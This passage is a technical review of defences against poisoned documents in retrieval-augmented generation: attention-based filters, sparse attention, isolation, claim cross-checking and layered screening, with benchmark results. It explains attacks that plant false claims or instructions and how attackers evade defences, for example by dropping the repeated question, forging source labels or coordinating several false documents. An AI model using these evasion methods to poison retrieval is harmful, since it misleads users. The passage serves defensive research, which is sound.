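Attention can also help to identify a false document when no credibility scores are available. If a single planted document controls the answer, it has probably received an unusual amount of attention. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, use this clue in the Attention-Variance Filter (AV Filter), which measures how much attention each document receives and deletes one that stands out. This reverses the order used in CrAM, which starts with a judgement about each document and changes the attention to match. Sparse Document Attention RAG (SDAG) instead blocks attention between documents without judging any of them.

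### Measuring each document's share

The AV Filter first has the model answer the question from all the documents. It averages the attention weights over every layer and head, which gives one weight from each token of the answer to each token of the input. If Aᵢⱼ is the average weight from answer token i to input token j, the score of document t is

Score(t) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

where i covers the whole answer and j covers the document's tokens. The filter then turns the scores into percentages:

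Share(t) = 100 × Score(t) / (sum of all the documents' scores)

A long document can get a high score just by having more tokens. Two other versions of the filter therefore count only the five or ten tokens in each document that receive the most attention.

With the shares in hand, the filter works as follows:

1. Sort the documents by share and run the model again. Models tend to favour text near the end of the input, and sorting reduces this effect.
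2. Calculate the variance of the shares, which is their average squared distance from the mean.
3. If the variance is above 26.2, delete the document with the largest share.
4. Repeat until the variance is low enough or the filter reaches its limit on deletions.

The operator limits how many documents the filter can delete by assuming a maximum proportion of false ones. In most of the tests, this proportion was set at one in ten, so the filter could delete only one document.

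With ten documents, the mean share is always 10%. Here are two invented cases:

| Shares | Variance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 8%, one at 28% | (9 × 2² + 18²) / 10 = 36 | The filter deletes the last document |
| Nine at 8.5%, one at 23.5% | (9 × 1.5² + 13.5²) / 10 = 20.25 | All ten stay |

When one document has share s and the other nine split the rest equally, the variance is (s − 10)² / 9, which exceeds 26.2 once s passes about 25.4%. Two planted documents with equal shares could each reach about 20%, or 40% together, without triggering the filter.

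Choudhary and colleagues ran Llama 2 on clean search results for RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, and set the threshold at the mean variance plus one standard deviation. This is low enough to flag some clean inputs, but they accept those errors because losing one sound document usually does less harm than keeping a false one.

### How well the filter works

Choudhary and colleagues tested five models against five attacks, four that plant misinformation and one that plants instructions. They used 100 questions from each dataset and gave the model ten documents, with one false document at a random position. A response counted as correct only if it contained the right answer and not the attacker's.

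The table shows results on RealtimeQA with documents from Google Search. The false documents came from PoisonedRAG, and the filter counted every token. Each cell gives the result without the filter, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 72.0% → 64.0% | 50.0% → 56.8% | 23.4% → 8.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.0% → 56.0% | 57.4% → 56.8% | 17.2% → 6.6% |
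| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% → 67.0% | 21.0% → 57.4% | 29.4% → 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 56.0% → 57.0% | 46.3% → 53.0% | 17.0% → 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% → 63.0% | 55.6% → 61.4% | 26.6% → 9.2% |

The filter reduced attack success for every model, but it greatly improved accuracy under attack only for Llama-3.1. Without a defence, about half of Llama-3.1's answers under attack contained neither the right answer nor the attacker's, so the false document was also causing other failures. RobustRAG, a defence that has the model answer from each document separately, did about as well as the filter for Llama-3.1 under attack, with 57.0% accuracy and 6.0% attack success. Without an attack, RobustRAG's accuracy was 61.0%, six points below the filter's.

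Across all five models and three sets of questions with Google Search results, the filter lowered accuracy on clean inputs by an average of 4 points. In tests of Mistral-7B and Llama 2, it deleted a sound document from 9% to 36% of clean inputs, depending on the model and dataset.

On RealtimeQA, Llama-3.1's accuracy fell by 4.0 points on clean inputs and rose by 36.4 points under attack, so its overall accuracy would improve if more than about 10% of inputs contained a planted document. For Mistral-7B and GPT-4o, that share would have to exceed 54%.

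GPT-4o is a closed model, so Choudhary and colleagues could not measure its attention. They had Mistral-7B process the same documents, used its attention to choose which one to delete, and gave the rest to GPT-4o. This works only if the same document stands out in both models' attention. If a false document misled GPT-4o but not Mistral, Mistral's attention might be concentrated on the sound documents behind its own correct answer. CrAM can't use a second model this way, because it has to change the attention of the model that writes the answer.

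Attackers who optimise their documents against the filter can succeed up to 35% of the time, but they need a lot of computing power and detailed knowledge of the system.

Ordinary attacks may have been easier to catch because their false documents were longer. Choudhary and colleagues repeated the text of each PoisonedRAG document to strengthen the attack, which made these documents about 390 characters long, while the sound ones averaged about 190. A filter that counts every token tends to delete longer documents. Length cannot explain the whole result, because the version that counts only five tokens per document still gave Llama-3.1 an accuracy of 53.8% and an attack success rate of 7.2%.

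Kumar and Sahaym (2026) show in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* how much such details can matter. They tested RAGuard, a filter that examines a document's content instead of the model's attention. When they deleted the target question from the start of PoisonedRAG's documents, the retriever still fetched 93% of them, but the share that RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. An equivalent test of the AV Filter would use false documents that are not repeated and are the same length as the sound ones.

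### Other ways to detect unusual influence

Instead of deleting a document, a system can use attention to flag an answer as suspect. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, do this with a detector called D-SCAN. One of its main measures is the entropy of the attention that documents receive:

H = −Σₖ wₖ ln wₖ

Here wₖ is document k's share of the attention, adjusted for the document's length. The entropy H is highest when the documents have equal shares. With five documents at 20% each, H is 1.61. If one document has 60% and the other four have 10% each, H falls to 1.23.

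D-SCAN combines entropy with other attention measures in a simple classifier trained on clean and attacked inputs. Ren and colleagues tested it with Llama-3.1-8B on inputs of five documents, two of which they replaced with PoisonedRAG documents in the attacked version. With ten runs of the model per question, its AUC was 0.934 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 0.906 on MuSiQue and 0.833 on HotpotQA. With a single run, the AUCs fell to between 0.801 and 0.881.

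The detector also worked when an attack failed to change the answer, so it could give an operator early warning of planted documents. However, the training and test documents came from the same kind of attack, so the results do not show how well the detector would work against a different kind.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that finds influential keywords recurring across the retrieved documents, then checks whether those words affect the model's predictions. TRACE can detect an attack and also identify the answer the attacker wanted.

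### When the correct document stands out

A document that receives high attention may have shaped the answer, but it isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose a user asks for a little-known company's chief executive, and only one of ten retrieved documents names her. The model should rely heavily on that document. If it receives 28% of the attention and the others receive 8% each, the variance is 36, the same as in the example with a false document, so the AV Filter would delete the only source of the correct answer.

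The shares cannot separate the two cases, because the cases differ in what the documents claim and whether those claims are true, and the filter measures neither. A credibility score could help. The system could keep the document that stood out if its score was high, and delete it with more confidence if its score was low.

The AV Filter works without credibility scores by assuming that false documents are a minority, that the sound documents agree, and that at least two of them support the correct answer. The true claim's influence is then spread over several documents, while the false claim's is concentrated in a few. These assumptions are reasonable for a popular question with many good pages, but they fail in a data void, where good pages are scarce. They may often fail on Natural Questions too, because many searches for its questions find only one document with the answer.

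With Wikipedia passages and no attack, the version of the AV Filter that counts five tokens per document lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 59% to 43% and Llama 2's from 46% to 34%. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed. Counting every token left all three models at or near their original accuracy, but with Llama 2, planted instructions succeeded 45.6% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 6.4% for the five-token version. An operator may therefore have to choose between a version that catches more attacks and one that keeps more correct documents.

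The filter can miss false documents that agree with each other, because several of them can share the attention and none stands out. When four of the ten documents were false, PoisonedRAG still succeeded about 33% of the time on multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, averaged across the models. The filter is also designed for attacks that aim for a particular answer. A document that changes the tone of the response or extracts private data might leave a different pattern of attention.

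### Blocking attention between documents

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, which appeared in February 2026, takes SDAG from earlier work on making RAG faster. In an ordinary model, a document's tokens can attend to every document before it. A false claim in document 1 can therefore alter the vectors for document 2 before the model starts writing its answer. The researchers argue that retrieved documents have no natural continuity to justify this mixing, and that it becomes harmful when the documents conflict.

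SDAG blocks it with a mask. For a token r and any token c that does not come after it, the mask is

M(r, c) = 1 if c is in the opening instructions, if r is in the question or the answer, or if r and c are in the same document

M(r, c) = 0 otherwise

A value of 1 allows r to attend to c, and 0 prevents it. With three documents, the mask has this effect:

| Token's location | Instructions | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
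|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Document 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Document 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Question or answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SDAG needs no calibration because it applies the same mask in every head and layer. Unlike CrAM, it lets the question and the answer attend freely to every document, including the false one.

The researchers tested three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with three retrievers on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. GPT-4o wrote the false documents using PoisonedRAG's method. These results are for Llama-8B and the E5 retriever with one false document in the input. Each cell gives the result with ordinary attention, then with SDAG.

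| Dataset | Documents | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5 | 15% → 23% | 68% → 41% |
| HotpotQA | 10 | 18% → 26% | 66% → 28% |
| TriviaQA | 5 | 54% → 69% | 47% → 20% |
| TriviaQA | 10 | 57% → 74% | 41% → 11% |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 33% → 37% | 41% → 17% |
| Natural Questions | 10 | 35% → 37% | 36% → 10% |

Attack success fell much more than accuracy rose. On Natural Questions with ten documents, attack success fell by 26 points while accuracy rose by only 2, so SDAG mostly replaced the attacker's answers with other wrong ones. SDAG also helped a larger model, Llama-70B, reducing the attack success rate on Natural Questions with five documents from 39% to 18%.

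SDAG is weaker against several false documents that support the same answer. When three of the ten retrieved documents were false, it reduced attack success on Natural Questions only from 55% to 43%, and accuracy stayed at 20%. Combining it with RAGDefender, which removes suspect documents before the model answers, reduced attack success to 14%, but accuracy was slightly lower than with RAGDefender alone (34% compared with 38%).

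The researchers' explanation for SDAG's success does not fully fit their main test, which put the false document last, where no sound document could attend to it even with ordinary attention. Further tests put the false document first, where it could affect all the others. For Llama-8B with five documents, SDAG reduced attack success on Natural Questions by 14 points when the false document came first and by 18 when it came last. For Qwen-7B with ten documents, the reductions were 33 and 19 points. Protecting sound documents from the false one may account for some of SDAG's benefit, especially for Qwen, but much of the benefit appears even when the false document comes last and cannot affect them.

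A false document at the end can still attend to the accurate documents before it. Its vectors may then contain more material relevant to the question, which would make the model rely on them more. SDAG would prevent this, but the tests do not measure this effect separately.

In another experiment, the researchers computed a sound document's internal vectors with either ordinary attention or SDAG, then had the model answer from that document's vectors alone. The correct answer was significantly less likely with the vectors from ordinary attention. This shows that attention between documents can make a sound document less useful, but the false document may not be the cause, because SDAG also blocks attention between sound documents.

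Attention between documents can be useful when a question requires several of them. For example, one document might name the university where Einstein taught, and another might give the city that university is in. With ordinary attention, the later document's tokens can draw on the earlier one, but with SDAG the model can connect the two facts only when it processes the question and writes the answer.

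To measure the cost, the researchers gave the models 1,000 HotpotQA questions with only the documents needed to answer them. They then fine-tuned each model with the SDAG mask on 1,000 other HotpotQA questions:

| Model | Ordinary attention | SDAG | SDAG after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 78% | 71% | 92% |
| Qwen-7B | 78% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 79% | 73% | 80% |

SDAG lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points, so the models could still combine facts from separate documents in most cases. Fine-tuning more than made up for the loss. However, the researchers did not fine-tune ordinary-attention versions of the models on the same questions, so some of the improvement, particularly Llama's 21 points, may come from practice at HotpotQA. The test also contained no false documents, so it does not show whether the fine-tuned models kept their resistance to attack.

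### Weighting documents by the model's uncertainty

Qiu, Ou and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Based Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, isolate documents more completely. Their method, CLeHe, runs the model on each document separately and gives more weight to documents that make it more certain of the next token. It changes how the system combines the model's predictions, not the attention itself. For document j, the weight is

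wⱼ = exp(−Hⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(−Hₖ / τ)

where Hⱼ is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, and τ controls how strongly certainty counts. The system then averages the logarithms of the predicted probabilities using these weights.

Suppose the model gives "Cook" a probability of 0.9 and "Altman" 0.1 when given one document, but "Cook" 0.4 and "Altman" 0.6 when given another. The entropies are 0.33 and 0.67. With τ at 0.25, the value Qiu and colleagues used for Llama-3-8B, the first document gets 80% of the weight. With τ at 0.1, which they used for their other three models, it gets 97%.

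CLeHe then compares this combined prediction with what the model would predict from its own knowledge, without any documents. The score for each possible token is

(1 + β) ln p(with documents) − β ln p(without documents)

This favours tokens that the documents have made more likely. If Cook and Altman are equally likely with the documents, but Altman has a probability of 0.8 and Cook 0.05 without them, a β of 0.25 makes Cook twice as likely as Altman. The adjustment helps when the documents contain news the model has not learned, but it also makes a false document more likely to override something the model knows.

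Qiu and colleagues designed CLeHe to deal with irrelevant documents. Certainty is useful for that because, in their tests, the model was generally more certain with a document that contained the answer than with a similar one that did not. But a false document also contains a clear answer, so certainty is a poor guide to whether it is true. Ren and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG documents made Llama-3.1-8B more confident in its answers and more consistent across repeated answers to the same question. They gave the model all the documents together, whereas CLeHe processes them separately, but a document that states a falsehood plainly could have the same effect in both settings. CLeHe would then give the false document extra weight.

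## Removing, isolating and cross-checking documents

Operators can also defend a RAG system without changing the model's attention. They can control which documents reach the model, have it read each document separately, or compare the documents' claims. Most of these methods need only ordinary access to a model, so they work with closed models too.

### Ranking documents by source

The cheapest approach changes the retriever's ranking. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a fixed value for its type of source:

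score = similarity × source prior

They set the priors by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. A document of unknown origin gets 0.35. Here is how the formula reorders four documents about vaccine safety, with invented similarities:

| Document | Similarity | Prior | Score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated post | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 1 | 4 |
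| Blog | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2 | 3 |
| Government page | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 3 | 1 |
| Peer-reviewed study | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 4 | 2 |

If the system keeps two documents after reranking, the model reads the government page and the study instead of the post and the blog. In practice, the system fetches 15 candidates, reranks them and keeps five, with no extra model calls. Reranking still gives the model a weak source when nothing better is available, whereas a threshold would exclude it.

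Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the formula with ten questions on a collection of 120 health documents, ten of them false. Precision@5, the share of the top five documents that are on the right topic, whether true or false, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. False documents filled 14 of the 50 retrieved places, down from 16. Their number fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two, and every question still retrieved at least one.

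The test was favourable because every false document carried a label with a low prior, so this is a weak result. One possible reason is that a low prior can't offset a large difference in similarity. A user-generated post, with a prior of 0.40, outranks a government page whenever it is more than 2.25 times as similar to the question, which can happen when a small collection has few good pages on a topic.

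The method also relies on metadata to identify weak sources. If an attacker labels the AI-generated post as peer-reviewed, its score rises from 0.26 to 0.81 and it returns to first place. In another test, false documents with forged labels were harder to suppress. An operator could replace the hand-set priors with reliability estimates like RA-RAG's, but would still need to know where each document came from.

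### Removing documents that look alike

TrustRAG (2025) checks retrieved documents for signs of an attack. According to *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), it first compares the documents' embeddings and filters out unusually tight clusters. Planted documents often form such clusters because they all repeat the target question and support the same answer. TrustRAG then removes documents that conflict with the language model's internal knowledge. This second stage requires extra computation by the model, whereas the first uses only embeddings.

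Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG with ten planted documents for each of 1,000 questions per dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 8.2% of the time. They then designed an attack that does not repeat the question and mixes false claims with ordinary material, so that the planted documents look less alike. It succeeded 29.1% of the time on HotpotQA, 9.1% on Natural Questions and 15.6% on MS-MARCO, so TrustRAG still stopped most attempts. A simpler filter, which deletes documents containing a close copy of the question, kept the success rates of the older attacks below 12%. The new attack succeeded against that filter 75.2% of the time on HotpotQA.

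TrustRAG's bigger problem is what it does to accurate documents. Jung and colleagues ran it without any attack on HotpotQA and on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that no model could know from training:

| | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Documents deleted by TrustRAG | 91.5% | 12.8% |
| Accuracy with ordinary RAG | 29.1% | 49.1% |
| Accuracy with TrustRAG | 5.8% | 43.7% |
| Accuracy with no documents | 3.3% | 37.2% |

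TrustRAG removed about 90% of the benefit of retrieval on NeoQA. On HotpotQA, it removed 5.4 points, nearly half of the 11.9 that retrieval had added. Tests with old questions understate this loss because the model can answer many of them from memory.

Changing the similarity threshold did not solve the problem, as accuracy on NeoQA stayed between 4.3% and 12.6% at every setting Jung and colleagues tried. This suggests that clustering is not the only cause, and that the comparison with the model's own knowledge may also delete documents that are merely unfamiliar. Accurate documents about one event will often resemble each other too.

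Under the new attack, Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA with TrustRAG was 33.8%, lower than with no documents. A system can therefore have a low attack success rate and still be less accurate than it would be without retrieval.

### Answering from each document separately

Isolation does not require identifying the false documents. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers. This guarantees that an attacker who inserts up to a certain number of false documents cannot change the result, whatever those documents contain, because each one can influence only its own answer.

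A plain vote, simpler than a working system needs, shows where such a guarantee comes from. Suppose that six of ten documents give "Altman", one gives "Cook" and three give no answer. Each planted document that enters the top ten pushes out another, so it can take one vote from Altman and add one to Cook. After two replacements, Altman still wins by four votes to three. After three, Cook wins by four to three. In general, the answer is safe from m planted documents if

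votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > 2m

The guarantee disappears when few documents contain the answer. If one document names Altman and the other nine don't mention the subject, the correct answer leads by only one vote, and one planted document can overturn it. Jung and colleagues say RobustRAG assumes that fewer than half of the retrieved documents are malicious. Their attacks violated that assumption, and PoisonedRAG succeeded against RobustRAG 52.9% of the time on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B.

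Isolation also works poorly for questions that need several documents. One such question is "In which city was OpenAI's chief executive born?" if one document names Sam Altman as chief executive and another says that Altman was born in Chicago without mentioning OpenAI. Neither contains the whole answer, so a model that reads them separately may answer "I don't know" both times. SDAG is less restrictive because the final answer can still draw on both documents.

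With ten documents, isolation requires ten model calls, plus any needed to combine the answers. The calls are short and can run in parallel, so the delay can be much smaller than if they ran one after another.

### Letting the readers debate

MADAM-RAG, which Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, developed, begins with the same separate readings but then lets the readers respond to one another:

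1. Give each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone.
2. Have an aggregator, another copy of the model, combine the answers and explain its reasoning.
3. Show each reader the combined answer and the explanation, and let it keep or revise its own answer.
4. Repeat until no reader changes its answer, or until three rounds have passed.

The debate is meant to distinguish falsehoods from legitimate disagreement. In one example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. The documents give 1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for a professor with the same name, and a false date of 1998. A majority vote would return at most one date, but the aggregator can report both correct dates and reject the false one.

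Wang and colleagues compared the debate with a prompt containing all the documents. They tested both on FaithEval, which contains documents with altered facts, and on RAMDocs, a new set of 500 ambiguous questions with some false and irrelevant documents mixed in. A response counted as correct only if it included every valid answer and no wrong ones.

| Model | FaithEval, ordinary prompt | FaithEval, debate | RAMDocs, ordinary prompt | RAMDocs, debate |
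|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% | 43.1% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% | 57.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 38.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The debate helped a great deal on FaithEval but much less on RAMDocs, where Llama's gain of 1.8 points could be due to chance. A separate test used 200 questions, each with two valid answers and one document supporting each answer. The researchers then added one to three documents supporting the same wrong answer. The debate remained more accurate than the other methods, but its accuracy also fell as the number of false documents increased.

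With five documents, three rounds take up to 18 model calls, 15 for the readers and three for the aggregator. That is three times as many as one round, but the later rounds help less. On FaithEval, Llama gained 10.5 points over the ordinary prompt after one round and only another 5.3 from the next two.

### Mapping which claims agree

MIRAGE (misinformation defence for long answers) compares claims with a small classifier instead of a debate, so it needs only one call to the main language model. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, treat each sentence in the retrieved passages as a claim and proceed as follows:

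1. Pair claims from different documents that share enough words.
2. Use the classifier to estimate whether the claims in each pair support or contradict each other.
3. Search for evidence against the most prominent claims.
4. Give each claim a score, based mainly on how many others support it, with smaller adjustments for its website's reputation and its relevance.
5. Remove claims one by one as long as this improves the total for the set.

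The total for a set of claims is

F = sum of claim scores + sum of support − sum of contradiction

Suppose two claims name Altman as OpenAI's chief executive and have scores of 1.0 and 0.9, while a third names Cook and has a score of 0.6. The first two support each other with a strength of 0.8, and each contradicts the third with a strength of 0.9. Keeping all three gives F = 2.5 + 0.8 − 1.8 = 1.5. Removing the Cook claim raises F to 1.9 + 0.8 = 2.7, so MIRAGE removes it. If two claims named Cook and one named Altman, with the same scores and strengths, MIRAGE would remove the correct claim.

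As a final check, if the remaining claims still contradict one another too often or come from too few websites, the model ignores the documents and answers from what it learned in training.

Eletter and colleagues tested MIRAGE on four sets of questions that call for long answers. GPT-4o-mini created the false passages by making small changes to genuine ones. The researchers measured factuality with an F1 score based on the claims in each answer that evidence supports. These are the averages for GPT-4o-mini as the answering model:

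| Method | Half of passages false | All passages false |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary RAG | 53.9 | 39.9 |
| RobustRAG | 49.8 | 29.2 |
| TrustRAG | 57.9 | 39.6 |
| MADAM-RAG | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| MIRAGE | 83.4 | 78.0 |

MIRAGE was the only defence here to beat answering without documents. The ranking of the others is less certain because Eletter and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves and the results varied by model. With Qwen3-8B and half the passages false, for example, RobustRAG averaged 58.2 and ordinary RAG 46.6.

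Much of MIRAGE's success comes from using the model's memory when its check rejects the documents. Its check accepted the documents for 87.2% of questions when all the passages were genuine, 48.6% when half were false, and none when all were false. The score of 78.0 in the last column therefore measures what GPT-4o-mini remembers and is close to its score without retrieval.

This fallback was unusually safe on these questions because Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.6 from memory and only 70.6 with ordinary RAG and genuine passages. It would be nearly useless on NeoQA, where the same model answered 3.3% of questions correctly without documents.

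The false passages were also easier to detect than those in a coordinated attack would be, because GPT-4o-mini altered each one separately and their errors often conflicted. Planted documents that repeat the same falsehood would appear in the graph as supporting each other, a weakness Eletter and colleagues acknowledge.

Requiring support from several websites offers some protection against a single attacker. When all the passages were false, dropping this requirement lowered the score from 78.0 to 57.3, more than removing any other single part of the method did. But the Pravda network publishes on about 150 sites, so it could meet the requirement without any independent support.

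### Scoring single claims

ReliableRAG combines claim-level checking with credibility scores. Jiang and colleagues first have a language model turn each document into short facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Sam Altman – runs – OpenAI". A model then rates each fact from 0 to 10, checking whether the subject and object exist and whether the stated relation between them is true. The fact's reliability is

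reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

where α sets the balance between the two. With α at 0.5 and both measures on a scale from 0 to 1, invented values might give these results:

| Fact | Relevance | Credibility | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman runs OpenAI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Cook runs OpenAI | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Paris is the capital of France | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

Because the formula adds the two measures, a true statement can outrank a false one that is more relevant to the question. ReliableRAG therefore has a model choose useful facts from the top of the ranking and link them into chains. For the question about the chief executive's birthplace, the model might first choose "Altman runs OpenAI". The system then adds this fact to the question and recalculates relevance, which moves "Altman was born in Chicago" up the ranking. A system that isolates documents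 cannot connect these two facts if they are in different documents.

With one false document per question and estimated scores, the better version of ReliableRAG had the highest exact-match score in all nine combinations of model and dataset. With Llama3-8B, it scored 40.3 on HotpotQA, 29.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 19.5 on MuSiQue. These results were 1.8 to 6.5 points higher than those from putting document scores in the prompt.

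Detecting falsehoods explains only part of the improvement. With ideal scores, ReliableRAG raised Llama's HotpotQA result from 19.3 to 53.4. Without the credibility and relevance ratings, it still reached 37.8, so more than half of the gain came from extracting facts and building chains.

The method also depends heavily on good ratings. When estimated scores replaced ideal ones, this version lost an average of 12.7 points, compared with 8.7 for CrAM, although ReliableRAG started from a higher level. In one test on HotpotQA, its other version improved slightly as Jiang and colleagues added false documents. They suggest that it recovers accurate facts from these documents, which is plausible because some of them name the correct answer while denying it.

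The system needs model calls to extract and rate the facts in the documents, but it can make these in advance. Choosing facts takes further calls for every question. If the system kept five chains for up to four steps, it would need one call for the first step, up to five for each of the other three, and one to write the answer, or up to 17 in total.

### Combining several defences

Since each method has a different weakness, using several together seems sensible. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, tested this idea with three layers:

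1. **Screening.** Check each document for signs of an attack, such as the exact wording of the target question.
2. **Trust scores.** Rate the retrieved documents and delete those that score below 0.35.
3. **A vote.** Have Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 answer from the remaining documents. If fewer than two agree, drop the least trusted third, retrieve again and repeat the vote once.

The trust score in the second layer is

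trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Consistency is the share of a document's words that also appear in the other retrieved documents. The vote takes three model calls, or six if the models have to repeat it.

With five PoisonedRAG documents for each of 100 questions, the system reduced attack success on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. The first layer accounted for nearly all of this reduction. Every planted document scored exactly 0.5 for repeating the question, which was also the threshold for blocking a document.

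Mohanty and colleagues gave the planted documents ordinary titles and removed the question from them. All 500 passed the screening. The attack then succeeded 56% of the time without a defence and 62% with all three layers. On HotpotQA, the figures were 86% and 85%. The last two layers therefore gave no measurable protection against an attacker who had changed only the formatting.

The researchers attribute the higher rate on Natural Questions partly to the repeated vote, which they say discards accurate documents. But in a related experiment with a fixed number of planted documents, this happened on only one of 100 questions when two of the five documents were false, and never when three or more were. The choice of models may also have contributed, because Claude sometimes gave the correct answer or pointed out the conflict but was outvoted by the two smaller models.

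That experiment also shows how little agreement between models proves when they all read the same documents:

| False documents out of five | Attack success rate | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when nearly all their answers were wrong. Using models from three companies varies their training but does not make their evidence independent. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that isolation is better founded than their own voting method, because isolation prevents one false document from influencing every answer.

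### When a minority becomes a majority

Mohanty and colleagues expected the trust scores to work until half of the retrieved documents were false. To test this, they varied the false share and found the point at which false documents became more consistent with the rest than accurate ones were. That point was a false share of 0.214 on Natural Questions, 0.251 on HotpotQA and 0.558 on MS-MARCO, so the limit of about 0.21 is specific to Natural Questions.

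The expected limit was wrong because the consistency measure counts shared words, not documents. Suppose two of five documents make the same false claim in similar language, and 80% of each one's words appear elsewhere in the set. The three accurate documents discuss different aspects of the subject, and only 55% of their words appear elsewhere. The false documents therefore score higher despite being a minority.

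The researchers' results show that this explanation is incomplete. They turned it into a formula that predicted limits of 0.459, 0.417 and 0.508 for the three collections, and rejected the formula when the measurements disagreed. Also, one false document among five is a share of 0.2, just below 0.214, and it has no other false document to agree with. A single planted text can apparently match the subject's vocabulary almost as well as the genuine ones do.

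The figure marks where the consistency measure reverses, but the whole system degrades gradually. Attack success was already 13% with one false document and rose steadily after that. The researchers also tagged the planted documents as poisoned, which gave accurate documents an advantage of 0.18 in the trust score. A real operator would not have these tags.

Other defences also make some version of the majority assumption. CrEst relies on distances between embeddings, and MIRAGE relies on supporting claims and the number of websites. The Attention-Variance Filter requires the true answer's influence to be spread over several documents. Each can fail even when false documents are a minority of the retrieved set, if those documents dominate what the method measures.

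Even a vote with one answer per document can fail when well under half of the documents are planted. Most searches for Natural Questions find only one document with the answer among the top five, so one planted document can tie the vote and two can win it. When two are planted, the other three may all be accurate, but two of those do not address the question.

Agreement among most of the retrieved documents would be useful only if they came from independent sources and answered the question. Mohanty and colleagues suggest limiting how many retrieved documents can come from the same source, but have not tested this. This limit would stop one website from filling the results, but not a network of websites whose common owner is unknown.
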